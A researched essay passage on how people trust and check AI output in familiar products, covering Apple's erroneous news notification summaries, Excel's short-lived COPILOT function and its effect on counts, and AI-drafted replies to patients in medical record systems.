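The chatbot's accuracy had no detectable effect on whether people looked elsewhere. They were more likely to open ordinary websites when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but this didn't help them overall because it led them to reject right answers as well as wrong ones. Like the participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, they had trouble telling which answers needed checking.

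People who trusted chatbots more opened fewer outside sources and sent the chatbot more messages. They were also more likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. People whose trust was one standard deviation higher had roughly twice the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer. Yazan and colleagues treat this trust as an attitude people had before the task, but they measured it afterward. Participants who checked the answers would have found several mistakes, which may have lowered the trust they reported.

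A 50% error rate is far higher than most people would expect from a current chatbot. Someone who never checked the answers may have reasonably relied on their experience with tools that are usually right. The experiment shows that such a person won't necessarily notice when a chatbot gets much worse. It can't show whether they would be less likely to notice in a familiar product, because all participants used the chatbot on a survey page.

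The researchers varied the chatbot's manner by giving half the participants neutral answers and the other half the same content with emojis and the opening "Amazing question!" The friendly version roughly doubled the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer. The estimated effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large but fell just short of statistical significance, so friendliness may make people more likely to agree with an answer whether or not it is right.

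Opening ordinary websites did not make participants more accurate. Yazan and colleagues had chosen questions on which online sources conflict, so a quick search could easily turn up a page that repeated the chatbot's mistake. Participants who tended to consult other AI tools gave more correct answers, but they were no more accurate on questions where they consulted those tools more than usual. Their advantage may therefore have come from the kind of people they were rather than from the extra checking.

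## Apple's AI summaries of news notifications

In December 2024, some iPhone owners saw a false headline under the name and logo of BBC News. Apple's AI had written it, and the BBC had published nothing of the kind. Readers of Apple's news summaries could easily credit or blame the publisher instead of Apple. This differs from Google's AI Overviews, which appear on Google's own page, so readers who hold Google responsible for them are correct.

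### How several alerts became one line

News apps send short alerts to a phone's lock screen, and the iPhone can stack alerts from the same app. In late 2024 Apple began offering summaries of these stacks on its newest phones, as part of its Apple Intelligence features. A language model condenses the alerts into one line, with a few words about each, separated by semicolons. Apple said this would let people "scan for key details".

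The model is given the text it summarizes, so unlike an AI search feature, it can't go wrong by fetching a bad page. But it can misread an alert or lose its meaning by shortening it. Willison (2024) wrote in *14th December 2024* that, as he understood it, the model runs on the phone and has about 3 billion parameters, the values set during training. That is small for a language model, and small models generally make more mistakes.

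The phone shows the AI summary beside the news app's logo, where the app's own words would normally appear. In the first version, only a small icon marked it as a summary.

The best-known error came in the week the feature launched in the UK. According to BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*, one summary began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione had not shot himself. Police had arrested him over the murder of Brian Thompson, the head of an American health insurer. The rest of the summary, about Syria and a police raid on the South Korean president's office, was accurate.

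BBC News' *Apple urged to withdraw 'out of control' AI news alerts* later showed one of the BBC's real alerts above the false line. That alert was about the "CEO shooting suspect" having an angry outburst outside court. If the model was condensing this alert or a similar one, it kept the name and the shooting but presented the suspect as the victim.

BBC News' *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final* describes two more errors, both on 3 January 2025. Users of the BBC News app read that the darts player Luke Littler had won the world championship, hours before the final began. The original story was about his semi-final win. Some BBC Sport users read that the "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal" had come out as gay. Nadal is Spanish, and the story seems to have been about a Brazilian player, Joao Lucas Reis da Silva. The same BBC Sport summary included the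 correct information that Littler had yet to play in the final, so someone with both apps could have used it to catch the error about him.

The BBC was not the only publisher affected. A screenshot appeared to show a November summary under the New York Times logo that read "Netanyahu arrested", when the International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest. The BBC could not independently verify the screenshot.

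Most of these summaries combined a false item with true ones. A reader who already knew the news from Syria and South Korea would have recognized two of the three items as true, and so would have had a reason to believe the false one.

### Apple's response

The BBC complained in December, saying that audiences must be able to trust anything "published in our name". Apple declined to comment at the time and first responded formally on 6 January. It said the features were still in beta testing, the summaries were optional, and an update would make it clearer when Apple Intelligence had written the text.

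Reporters Without Borders (RSF), which campaigns for press freedom, objected that a clearer label "just transfers the responsibility to users". RSF, Britain's National Union of Journalists and Alan Rusbridger, a former editor of The Guardian, wanted Apple to withdraw the feature. In mid-January, after another error involving The Washington Post, Apple suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps.

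Reporters Without Borders (RSF) said Apple's AI summaries should not return until there was "zero risk" of an inaccurate headline, according to BBC News' *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. No summariser or newsroom could meet that standard. A fairer test would be whether people who read the summaries end up with more false beliefs than people who glance at the original alerts.

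| Version | News and entertainment apps | Other apps |
|---|---|---|
| iOS 18.1, late 2024 | Summaries with a small icon | Summaries with a small icon |
| iOS 18.3, January 2025 | No summaries | Italics and the icon |
| iOS 26, autumn 2025 | Optional summaries in italics, with the line "Summarized by Apple Intelligence" | Italics, without that line |

According to Apple's release notes for iOS 18.3, in MacRumors' *Here Are Apple's Full Release Notes for iOS 18.3* (2025), the italics are meant to distinguish summaries from other notifications. The update also let people turn off an app's summaries from the lock screen. According to 9to5Mac, they do this by swiping left on the notification, tapping "Options" and choosing "Turn Off Summaries". iDownloadBlog's *Apple has temporarily disabled notification summaries for news and entertainment* reports that the settings page now described the feature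 as beta and included a warning that summarization "may change the meaning of the original headlines".

Apple brought back news summaries in July 2025 in a test version of iOS 26. Apple said it had improved them, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025), and users could now accept or refuse them for each category of app. Anyone who chose news summaries saw a warning in bright red text that ended "Verify information" (9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*). The first summarised stack of notifications from a news app also had "Continue" and "Turn Off" buttons. These appear only once, but a line naming Apple Intelligence stays on every news summary, according to 9to5Mac's *Here’s what Apple Intelligence summarized news notifications look like on iOS 26*.

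The feature is still available. Apple's *iPhone User Guide* for iOS 27 describes summaries of "long or stacked notifications" and mentions no further changes for news.

It is hard to say whether the summaries are now accurate enough. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new* reports that its writer used to notice about one wrong summary a week across all apps, but couldn't recall any since news summaries returned. The article also found no reports of new controversies. But TechRadar's *I’ve disabled this iOS 26 Apple Intelligence feature* describes turning summaries off because the reviewer thought they still weren't ready. These are two people's impressions, and they leave out any errors those people missed. Apple has said little about what it changed and has not published an error rate.

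### Two trusted names on one line

People trust the BBC to get the news right, and they trust an iPhone to show messages as the sender wrote them. When the iPhone summarises a BBC notification, they therefore have reason to think that the BBC wrote the summary and that it is probably true. Apple and the BBC earned that trust without using a small language model to rewrite headlines.

Someone who missed the icon was like a Google user who doesn't realise that AI wrote an Overview, except that they relied on the BBC's track record. Even if they deeply distrusted AI, they would have believed the summary as readily as any other BBC alert. The BBC also had no say in whether AI text appeared under its name, whereas Google and the British government chose to put AI text under theirs.

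The average calibration gap could still have been tiny. Suppose the 9to5Mac writer's phone showed 20 summaries a day, a made-up figure. One error a week would be one in 140, so the summaries would be more than 99% accurate, and a reader who believed all of them would overtrust the feature by less than 0.01. But for news, the severity of errors matters as well as their number, and a single error can be a false report that a named person has shot himself.

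Summaries of only a few words make such errors more likely because they leave no room for a source or a qualification, and the qualification is sometimes the main news. The Netanyahu summary left out the arrest warrant, which was the only event to report.

People can tap a summary to see the full alerts, according to Apple's *Use notifications on your iPhone or iPad*, so checking one takes much less work than opening and reading the sources of an AI Overview. But summaries are meant to save people from reading the alerts, and a reader who thinks they have understood the news has no reason to tap.

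Readers may be more likely to check startling claims. Many people who read that Mangione had shot himself would have wanted to know more, and they would have learned from the story that he hadn't. A summary that put a football team in the wrong round of a cup would make few people curious, and it would also be less likely to be shared as a screenshot on social media. The errors that became public may therefore be the ones readers were most likely to check.

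Italics don't help much with these problems. They set a text apart from the ones around it, but people also use them for titles and emphasis, and readers haven't learned to take them as a warning that the text may be wrong. The line "Summarized by Apple Intelligence" is clearer because it names the author, and it largely deals with the false attribution if people notice it. But it doesn't show whether a summary is reliable, because it looks the same under a correct summary and an invented one.

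People see the red warning when they set up the feature, perhaps months before they meet an error. They learn from it that a summary can change a headline's meaning, but not how often errors occur. The Government Digital Service found that a short warning on the start page of GOV.UK Chat was not effective enough. RSF was therefore right that labels leave readers to find the errors themselves, though a clear label should protect the BBC from some of the blame.

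Apple's summaries contained errors and appeared under other organisations' names, but no study measured how many readers believed the errors. The BBC thinks most people's summaries were probably unique, because each phone combines whichever alerts its owner receives. If Willison is right that the phone writes the summaries, even Apple may have no full record of what people saw. Users can report a bad summary to Apple, but by January 2025 the company had not disclosed how many had done so.

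### Whom people blame for a wrong summary

In October 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, published research on errors in AI answers about the news. The BBC also published a survey about who should be responsible for those errors. Neither the research nor the survey tested Apple's summaries.

For the EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. 31% had serious problems with sources, such as missing or incorrect attributions, and 20% had major inaccuracies.

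Gemini raised the 45% figure considerably. It had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing, while the other three assistants ranged from 30% to 37%. All four had to find their own sources and write full answers, so their error rates can't be applied to a feature that shortens alerts.

The survey covered 2,000 people across the UK. Ponsford (2025), in *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong*, gives the main results:

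- 36% said AI providers should ensure that AI responses are accurate and of good quality.
- 31% said the government or regulators should set and enforce the rules.
- 23% said news providers should carry responsibility for content associated with their name, even when AI summarisation caused the error.
- 35% instinctively agreed that the news source should be held responsible for errors in AI-generated news.

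The first three figures add up to 90%, so respondents probably had to choose one answer. The 35% seems to come from a separate question that asked whether they agreed with a statement. People often agree with a statement more readily than they would pick it from a list, which could explain why the 35% is higher than the 23%. On either measure, a large minority would hold the news organisation responsible for a mistake it didn't make.

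The BBC, quoted by Ponsford, argues that people who see a mistake in an AI summary may lose some confidence in the news organisation named in the summary, as well as in the AI tool. That would fit Stewart's finding that an association can harm the more reputable party. But these four figures are about responsibility, and someone can hold a news organisation responsible for an error without trusting its own reporting any less. The BBC, which published the survey and was a party to the dispute with Apple, also has an interest in showing that AI companies' mistakes hurt publishers.

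The survey may still understate the problem for phone notifications, because respondents were told that AI had made the error and could divide the blame between the AI company and the news source. An iPhone owner in December 2024 who overlooked the icon, and later learned that Mangione was unharmed, would have had only the BBC to blame.

Many people would not have doubted the summaries even if they had known that AI wrote them. Just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, trust AI to produce accurate summaries, according to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*. These figures don't show whether that trust is too high, but they suggest that naming Apple Intelligence on each summary will reassure some readers and make others more careful.

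## The COPILOT function in Microsoft Excel

In August 2025 Microsoft began testing COPILOT, an Excel function that put a language model's answer in a cell. Unlike Apple's summaries, which were for people to read, these answers could be used by other formulas as data for totals and charts.

### A model's answer in place of a formula's result

A user typed a request and, usually, a range of cells into the function. Pidgeon's launch post for Microsoft, *You can now bring AI to your formulas with COPILOT function*, gives the example of classifying customers' comments about a coffee machine with `=COPILOT("Classify this feedback", D4:D18)`. Excel sent the request and the contents of those 15 cells to GPT-4.1 mini, a model on Microsoft's servers, and the reply appeared in the grid. The model received nothing else from the workbook.

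Excel's SUM function always gives the same total for the same numbers, and anyone can check that total by adding them up. The COPILOT function could give different answers to the same request when Excel recalculated it, and Microsoft warned that results might also change as it updated the model. Pidgeon presented automatic recalculation as an advantage because it would keep results current when the data changed, but editing one comment could also change the labels on comments that nobody had edited.

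Microsoft listed the uses to avoid on a support page:

- numerical calculations, for which it recommended ordinary formulas such as SUM and AVERAGE
- looking up data in the workbook, for which Excel has XLOOKUP
- questions that need information from outside the prompt and the chosen cells
- recent or real-time data, because the model's knowledge stopped at June 2024
- work with legal, regulatory or compliance implications, including financial reporting

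ITPro's *Microsoft touts new Copilot features in Excel* notes that the support page was separate from the launch post, which did advise people to check the output. Office Watch's *Microsoft Drops Excel COPILOT()* reports that every use of the function in Excel came with the notice "AI-generated content may be incorrect". Users would therefore see a general warning in the program but had to find the support page to learn that the function was unsuitable for sums. Pidgeon wrote that Microsoft was looking into guidance for people who asked the function to add up a column.

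*Introducing Excel's New COPILOT Function* (Bastick, 2025), written for the accountants' body ICAEW, describes an early test of the function. Bastick gave it the starting sales and growth rates of five products and asked for five years of sales forecasts. The table looked convincing, but every figure in the final year was wrong. One cell showed 22,517 instead of 22,497, an error of less than 0.1%. Bastick thought such errors were dangerous because they were hard to spot. The cell showed the request but not how the figure was calculated, so a user could find the mistake only by redoing the calculation.

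### Counting complaints

Sorting comments was one of Microsoft's recommended uses. Suppose a company has 200 customer comments and asks COPILOT to label each one "complaint" or "other". The company then counts the complaints with a formula, `=COUNTIF(B2:B201,"complaint")`, and puts the total in a chart. It has followed Microsoft's advice, because it used AI for the language and a standard Excel function for the number.

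Now suppose the model mislabels 5% of the comments of each kind, an invented rate. If c is the true number of complaints, the model correctly labels 0.95c of them and wrongly adds 5% of the remaining comments:

count = 0.95c + 0.05(200 − c) = 10 + 0.9c

| True complaints | Complaints missed | Other comments counted as complaints | Total in the chart | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 9 | 28 | +40% |
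| 40 | 2 | 8 | 46 | +15% |
| 100 | 5 | 5 | 100 | 0 |
| 160 | 8 | 2 | 154 | −4% |

Each row contains ten wrong labels. When half the comments are complaints, the errors cancel and the total is exactly right. When complaints are rare, most of the errors are other comments wrongly labeled as complaints, so the total is too high. A reader who correctly expects 95% of the labels to be right could still be badly wrong about the total.

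The bias also distorts trends. If complaints fell by half, from 40 one month to 20 the next, the chart would show a fall of 39%, from 46 to 28. The errors could also run mostly in one direction, for example if the model classified politely worded complaints as neutral. If all ten errors were missed complaints, a true count of 40 would appear as 30.

COUNTIF counts labels correctly even when the labels are wrong, so Excel's record of counting correctly is no evidence that the labels are accurate. The cell with the total contains an ordinary formula, and neither that cell nor the chart indicates that AI produced the labels. Someone who sees the chart in a slide presentation can't look at the formulas.

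Missing labels are another risk. Microsoft limited users to 100 calls every ten minutes, so a separate formula for each of the 200 comments would have exceeded the limit. Pidgeon recommended sending a whole range in one call, but acknowledged that the function could leave out rows when it returned many results. The COUNTIF total for complaints would then be too low, without any warning. Counting all the labels would reveal the omission.

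Checking the labels themselves takes more work. If there are 40 true complaints, a user could find the eight wrongly labelled comments by reading the 46 labelled as complaints, but would have to read the other 154 to find the two missed complaints, which is most of the work the function was supposed to save.

A person sorting the comments by hand would make mistakes too, and the chart wouldn't show those either. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure, Analysing the EuSpRIG Horror Story Corpus* (2026) reviews real spreadsheet failures and describes wrong formulas and hidden structures as established problems that AI is likely to continue. Excel's arithmetic has been more reliable than the spreadsheets people build with it, so some readers may have trusted spreadsheet totals too much even before AI was involved.

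### Withdrawal and replacement

Microsoft offered the function only through two preview programmes, Microsoft 365 Insider and Frontier, so it never reached ordinary Excel users. Microsoft's *Excel* (2025), an entry in its list of planned features, listed general release for December 2026. But on 13 August 2026 Microsoft told administrators that it would withdraw the function, and it did so on 14 September. Microsoft's notice, *Frontier =COPILOT function in Excel will no longer be available* (2026), says only that the change "helps streamline the Copilot experience".

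According to Microsoft's *COPILOT Function*, old workbooks keep the results that the function had already calculated, but a cell that recalculates now shows a #NAME? error. COUNTIF skips cells with errors, so if the complaint labels came from several formulas and only some of them recalculated, the total would fall without showing an error.

Other workbooks may still contain the labels without showing that they came from COPILOT. While the function was available, Microsoft suggested that people who didn't want their results to change could copy them and paste them back as plain values, which removes the formula containing the word COPILOT.

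Microsoft now directs people to the Copilot pane, where they describe what they want in ordinary language. For example, they can ask Copilot to classify each comment and put the results in a new column. According to Microsoft's *Get started with Copilot in Excel*, the pane opens in edit mode, in which Copilot plans the task, changes the workbook directly and reviews the results. Users can instead ask for a plan to approve first, or choose a chat mode that doesn't change the workbook.

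For arithmetic, Copilot should be safer than the old function because it can write a normal Excel formula, which Excel calculates. The formula may still be the wrong one for the task, but anyone can inspect it. Labels are different, because judging the tone of a comment usually takes more than a formula. If Copilot enters the labels as plain text, the cells will show even less about their origin than a COPILOT formula did. Copilot's own review may not help much, since it could misread the same comment again.

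Microsoft tells users to review and verify anything Copilot creates before relying on it, and to avoid using it for decisions in sensitive areas such as finance, law and medicine. Yet its introduction to the same tool lists updating budgets and creating financial models among the tasks Copilot can help with. People usually build financial models to make financial decisions, although building the model isn't itself such a decision.

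### Confidence and checking at work

No study described here presented the same AI output both inside and outside a familiar office program, so none isolates the program's effect on trust. The research does show something about when office workers check AI output and how well.

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, collected 936 examples of tasks. For each example, participants said whether they had thought critically and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that AI could do the task. They reported critical thinking, such as checking the output against another source, in 59% of the examples.

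Each extra point of confidence in the AI was associated with roughly half the odds of reporting critical thinking (a coefficient of −0.69 in log odds). People who were more confident in their own ability to do the task, or to evaluate the AI's output, were more likely to report critical thinking. After adjustment for these task-specific ratings, general trust in generative AI made no detectable difference. Surveys that measure only general trust in AI may therefore miss the kind of trust that is related to whether people check its output.

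These correlations are based on self-reports. Lee and colleagues did not grade the AI's work, so checking less was not necessarily a mistake. The survey also provides little evidence about Excel or Word, because 97% of participants used ChatGPT at work, only 19% used Copilot inside Microsoft's products, and Lee and colleagues did not compare the tools.

Government trials of Copilot inside Microsoft's programs mostly measured satisfaction and time saved. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (Department for Business and Trade, 2025) describes a British trial with 1,000 licences. Among the 300 staff who kept diaries, those who used Copilot for data analysis estimated that it saved an average of 0.6 hours per task, after adjustment for unused results and extra work.

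The department also watched staff do set tasks with and without Copilot, and an analyst marked the results without knowing which were which.

| Task | Accuracy with Copilot (1–5) | Accuracy without | Time with Copilot | Time without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis in Excel | 1.5 | 2.7 | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s |
| Summarising reports | 4.0 | 2.5 | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s |

In Excel, people with Copilot were slower and less accurate than those without it, which contradicts the time savings recorded in the diaries. But the observed sessions included only 11 people across four kinds of task, so differences in skill could explain the results. If the pattern is real, someone who has seen Copilot summarise reports well would be wrong to expect the same quality in a spreadsheet, and the shared Copilot name and Microsoft product family would be poor guides to either feature's accuracy.

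Asked about false or misleading information presented as fact, 22% of diary respondents said they had noticed some and 43% said they had not.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions ran a larger trial, with 3,549 licences. *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (DWP, 2026) compared survey answers from 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users, and estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day and raised their ratings of their own work by 0.49 points on a seven-point scale. The department did not assign licences at random. Nobody independently assessed the work either, so users who overlooked Copilot's mistakes could have rated their work higher even if it had become less accurate.

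In the Australian Government's Copilot trial, 61% of managers could not confidently identify Copilot's output, according to *Evaluation findings*. In the complaints example, a manager who receives a chart may therefore not know to ask about the AI labels.

### People checking AI-made spreadsheets

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States. About 75% of those who answered a question about checking AI output said they did so at least some of the time. Researchers observed less checking in the *TableTalk* (2025) user study, where participants built spreadsheets with two AI tools and did very little testing with either. Evaluators later found formula errors in spreadsheets from each tool.

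The way people check AI output may also make some errors hard to find. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes a study of 22 professional analysts who reviewed AI-generated analyses. They first looked at what the tool had done, then examined the data more closely if something seemed wrong. A COPILOT formula shows only a request and an answer, so an analyst has no method to inspect. In the complaints example, a total of 46 instead of 40 would give an analyst little reason to look further.

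Showing people the AI's steps could help. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) introduces PISTA, an Excel add-in that stops after each step, explains it and shows the formula. Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, did one financial task with PISTA and another with a version that made all its changes at once and then summarised them.

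| Measure | Step by step | All at once |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requirements met | 53% | 50% |
| Problems found per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |

When they used the step-by-step version, participants explained more fully what the AI had done and said they felt more in control. But the finished spreadsheets were hardly better. The difference in the number of problems they found could be due to chance because there were so few participants, and that number includes problems the tool itself flagged.

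Participants nevertheless trusted the step-by-step version more. Seeing the work may have given them good reasons to trust particular steps, but almost half the requirements were still unmet at the end. One participant said they trusted PISTA more and so "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" in checking its work.

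## AI-drafted replies in medical record systems

When researchers gave 20 primary care physicians a set of AI-drafted replies to patients that included four bad ones, most of the physicians missed each error. Doctors should be better at catching errors in these drafts than someone who reads an AI summary on a search page, because they have medical training and can compare the draft with the patient's message.

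### From message to reply

Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025) report in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* that nearly 90% of US health systems have a patient portal, where patients can write to their care team. Olsen (2026) reports in *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds* that messages from patients rose by 153% between 2020 and 2025. Clinicians often answer these messages outside working hours.

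Patients' messages arrive in an inbox inside the electronic health record, which clinicians also use to look up notes and test results. If the hospital has turned on the drafting tool, a language model writes a reply, which appears below the message. The clinician can choose "Start with Draft" and edit the text, or "Start Blank Reply" and ignore it. The drafting tool is the feature embedded in the host product, the record system.

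Seven of the 23 studies that Hu and colleagues reviewed took place in working clinics. All seven used Epic's record system and OpenAI's GPT-4 to draft replies. Few of the 23 studies explained how much of a patient's record the model could use. A model given only the patient's message can't take their last blood test into account.

### An experiment with four bad drafts

In a simulation reported in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) had practising physicians from 13 sites in the Baltimore–Washington area review and edit AI-drafted replies to 18 typical patient messages. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors in the drafts. The right-hand column below lists what a physician would probably have needed to do to catch each one.

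| Error in the draft | How to catch it |
|---|---|
| A typo in the name of a medication | Read the draft closely |
| Outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination | Know the current guidance |
| No recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot | Assess the symptoms in the patient's message |
| A general answer about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes | Assess the symptoms in the message |

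PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* reports that physicians missed, on average, about two-thirds of the four bad AI drafts, and only one physician dealt with all of them. According to the medical reference service epocrates, between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error. Only five flagged the ketoacidosis.

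Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each bad draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited each bad draft without correcting the error. A hospital that counted every edited draft as checked would overestimate how well its clinicians were checking.

In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, 75% (15 physicians) that they were safe to use, and 70% that they were accurate. At least 14 of the 15 who considered the drafts safe had let through one or more errors.

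The physicians could still reasonably call the drafts mostly accurate, because 14 of the 18 (78%) had no such error, but they failed to spot the particular drafts that were wrong. Their belief that the drafts were safe is harder to defend, because one reply that overlooks ketoacidosis could do great harm even if the other 17 are fine.

Biro and colleagues suggest that the good drafts may have made the physicians less watchful, since people become more complacent as automation becomes more reliable. If so, physicians might be even less watchful in real clinics, where presumably fewer than four in 18 drafts contain serious errors. But physicians there may know the patient, and they would have more reason to be careful because a mistake could hurt someone.

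Omissions may be especially hard to catch in medical text too, according to *For the record*, a review of research on AI-written clinical notes. The experiment only weakly supports this. Fifteen physicians missed the ketoacidosis, but at least 13 missed the typo, and with so few participants a difference of two could easily be due to chance.

The same review reports a more encouraging result for human checking, which reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But a misheard word is often easier to notice than an error in a fluent answer about stomach viruses, because it makes the sentence look odd.

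The physicians' experiment was too small to give exact rates. If 13 of 20 physicians miss an error, the true rate among similar physicians could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. The experiment also had no group that answered the messages without AI, and some physicians might have missed the signs of a blood clot anyway. It didn't compare the same drafts inside and outside a record system either. It is therefore evidence that physicians can fail to catch errors, but not that they fail because they trust a familiar work tool.

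Hospitals still depend on this kind of review. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, a commentary on AI note-taking tools, argues that making clinicians formally responsible for a text does not ensure effective oversight.

### How often clinicians use the drafts

Health professionals leave most of the drafts unused. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, Mandal and colleagues (2025) studied the record system's logs for 75 health professionals in New York between October 2023 and August 2024. They started with the draft in 19.4% of cases. Use rose from 12% to 20% after the model's instructions were changed.

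Hu and colleagues give similar figures from three earlier pilots, by Garcia, English, Afshar and their respective colleagues.

| Study | Participants | Share of drafts used |
|---|---|---|
| Mandal and colleagues | 75 health professionals | 19.4% |
| Garcia and colleagues | 162 clinicians | 20% |
| English and colleagues | 119 clinicians and medical assistants | 12% |
| Afshar and colleagues | 27 physicians | 17.5% |
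| Afshar and colleagues, follow-up | The physicians and 17 nurses | 35.8% |

The increase in the last row came after nurses joined the pilot. English and colleagues also found that nurses were more likely than physicians to recommend the tool. A hospital-wide average can therefore hide large differences between jobs.

Clinicians also edit most of the drafts they use. In the pilot by Afshar and colleagues, they used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. If that is a share of all drafts, it is about 15% of the ones they used, much lower than the 35–45% of physicians who sent each bad draft unedited in the simulation. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, also found low use in live pilots and a near-universal need for edits.

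The time savings are inconsistent. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports that the median response time in New York was 331 seconds with a draft and 355 without one, but that time spent reviewing or ignoring drafts often offset the gain. Garcia and colleagues found no change in the time clinicians spent reading and replying, although clinicians reported a lower workload and less exhaustion.

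*AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time* (Yesil, 2026) is a much larger study, covering 983,154 replies by 1,542 clinicians at Columbia University Irving Medical Center before and after the center introduced Epic's drafting tool in December 2024. Overall turnaround time rose by 8.6% after the introduction, but was 29.5% shorter when clinicians used a draft. Clinicians may have used drafts mainly for simple questions, which they could have answered quickly anyway. The study did not measure accuracy, so it can't show whether they saved some of that time by checking less.

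### Why clinicians reject or rewrite drafts

A clinician can reject a draft without doubting its accuracy. The New York system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no response. Physicians there preferred short, neutral drafts, while support staff preferred warmer ones. In another pilot that Hu and colleagues reviewed, physicians complained that drafts were too nice and too focused on arranging visits.

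Physicians often edit practical details too. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) summarises research by Poursoltan and colleagues on how long different edits take. Messages involving clinical interpretation took the longest to edit individually, but scheduling edits were so frequent that they took the most time in total.

Researchers at Dartmouth estimated how much of a draft clinicians would want to keep. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, compared AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written to the same messages. They measured two things:

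- recall, the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contained
- precision, the share of the draft that matched the clinician's reply

Drafts from the best commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with added guidance on what replies should cover, contained less than half of what the clinician wanted to write (a recall of 0.43), and the clinician would delete about four-fifths of the drafted text (a precision of 0.20). Seegmiller and colleagues combined recall and precision into a score of 0.26, which they interpreted as a 26% reduction in editing, assuming that adding and deleting text are equally burdensome.

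The researchers also tested how well one clinician's reply would serve as a draft for another. The score was 0.24, slightly lower than Gemini's. Clinicians would apparently rewrite a colleague's message about as heavily as the AI's, so heavy editing is not good evidence that a draft is wrong or that the clinician distrusts AI.

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* reports that editing a draft may take longer than writing a reply. The researchers inferred this from the amount of editing and have not yet timed clinicians. Tim Burdick, a family physician who worked on the study, guesses that a draft would bring a substantial benefit only if physicians had to edit less than 30% of it. Colleagues told Burdick that drafts already save them about a quarter of their time on shorter messages.

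Some differences between AI drafts and clinicians' replies affect safety. Questions about symptoms appeared in 36% of clinicians' replies but in only 2% of drafts from three small models without special guidance. Those models' drafts included a medical assessment 89% of the time, compared with 34% for clinicians' replies. In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking an acid reflux drug wrote about constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the drug might require changes to her diet, which was plausible enough that a hurried clinician might have sent it. The physician instead asked whether she might be pregnant.

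### How errors can still get through

Leaving most drafts unused protects patients only if clinicians are more likely to reject the dangerous ones. Hu and colleagues cite a simulation with 100 invented messages from cancer patients in which about 7% of GPT-4's drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. At that rate, if clinicians used 194 of every 1,000 drafts, as in New York, and chose them only for their tone, length or relevance, about 14 of those 194 would be dangerous. If they then missed two-thirds of those errors, as the physicians in Biro and colleagues' experiment did, about nine dangerous replies would reach patients.

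This is an illustration, not an estimate, because the three figures come from different studies and cancer patients' messages are riskier than most. Clinicians who reject a draft as irrelevant may also be rejecting it because it misses the medical problem, which would make the number lower. But it shows how clinicians can reject four-fifths of drafts and still send some dangerous ones.

Newer models seem to write better drafts. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated drafts for 51 messages without knowing which system had written them. Epic's drafts averaged 2.95 out of 5, compared with 4.27 for a system using GPT-4.1 and 4.39 for one using Gemini 2.5 Pro. The clinicians also thought the newer drafts would need less editing, but the study did not establish that those drafts were clinically safe.

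Better drafts could lead clinicians to use more of them. If the share of dangerous drafts halved but clinicians used three times as many drafts, the number of dangerous AI-drafted replies reaching patients would rise by half, even if clinicians checked as carefully as before. Patients might still be safer overall, because clinicians also make mistakes in replies they write themselves.

### What patients know about the reply

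A patient who receives a reply through the portal has good reason to think it reflects their clinician's judgment. In one pilot that Hu and colleagues reviewed, patient advisors could not tell whether AI or a person had written 76% of the messages. A patient who doesn't know that AI drafted a reply will judge it by their trust in the clinician, much as iPhone owners who missed Apple's icon judged its summaries by their trust in the BBC. Unlike the BBC, the clinician has had a chance to correct the text.

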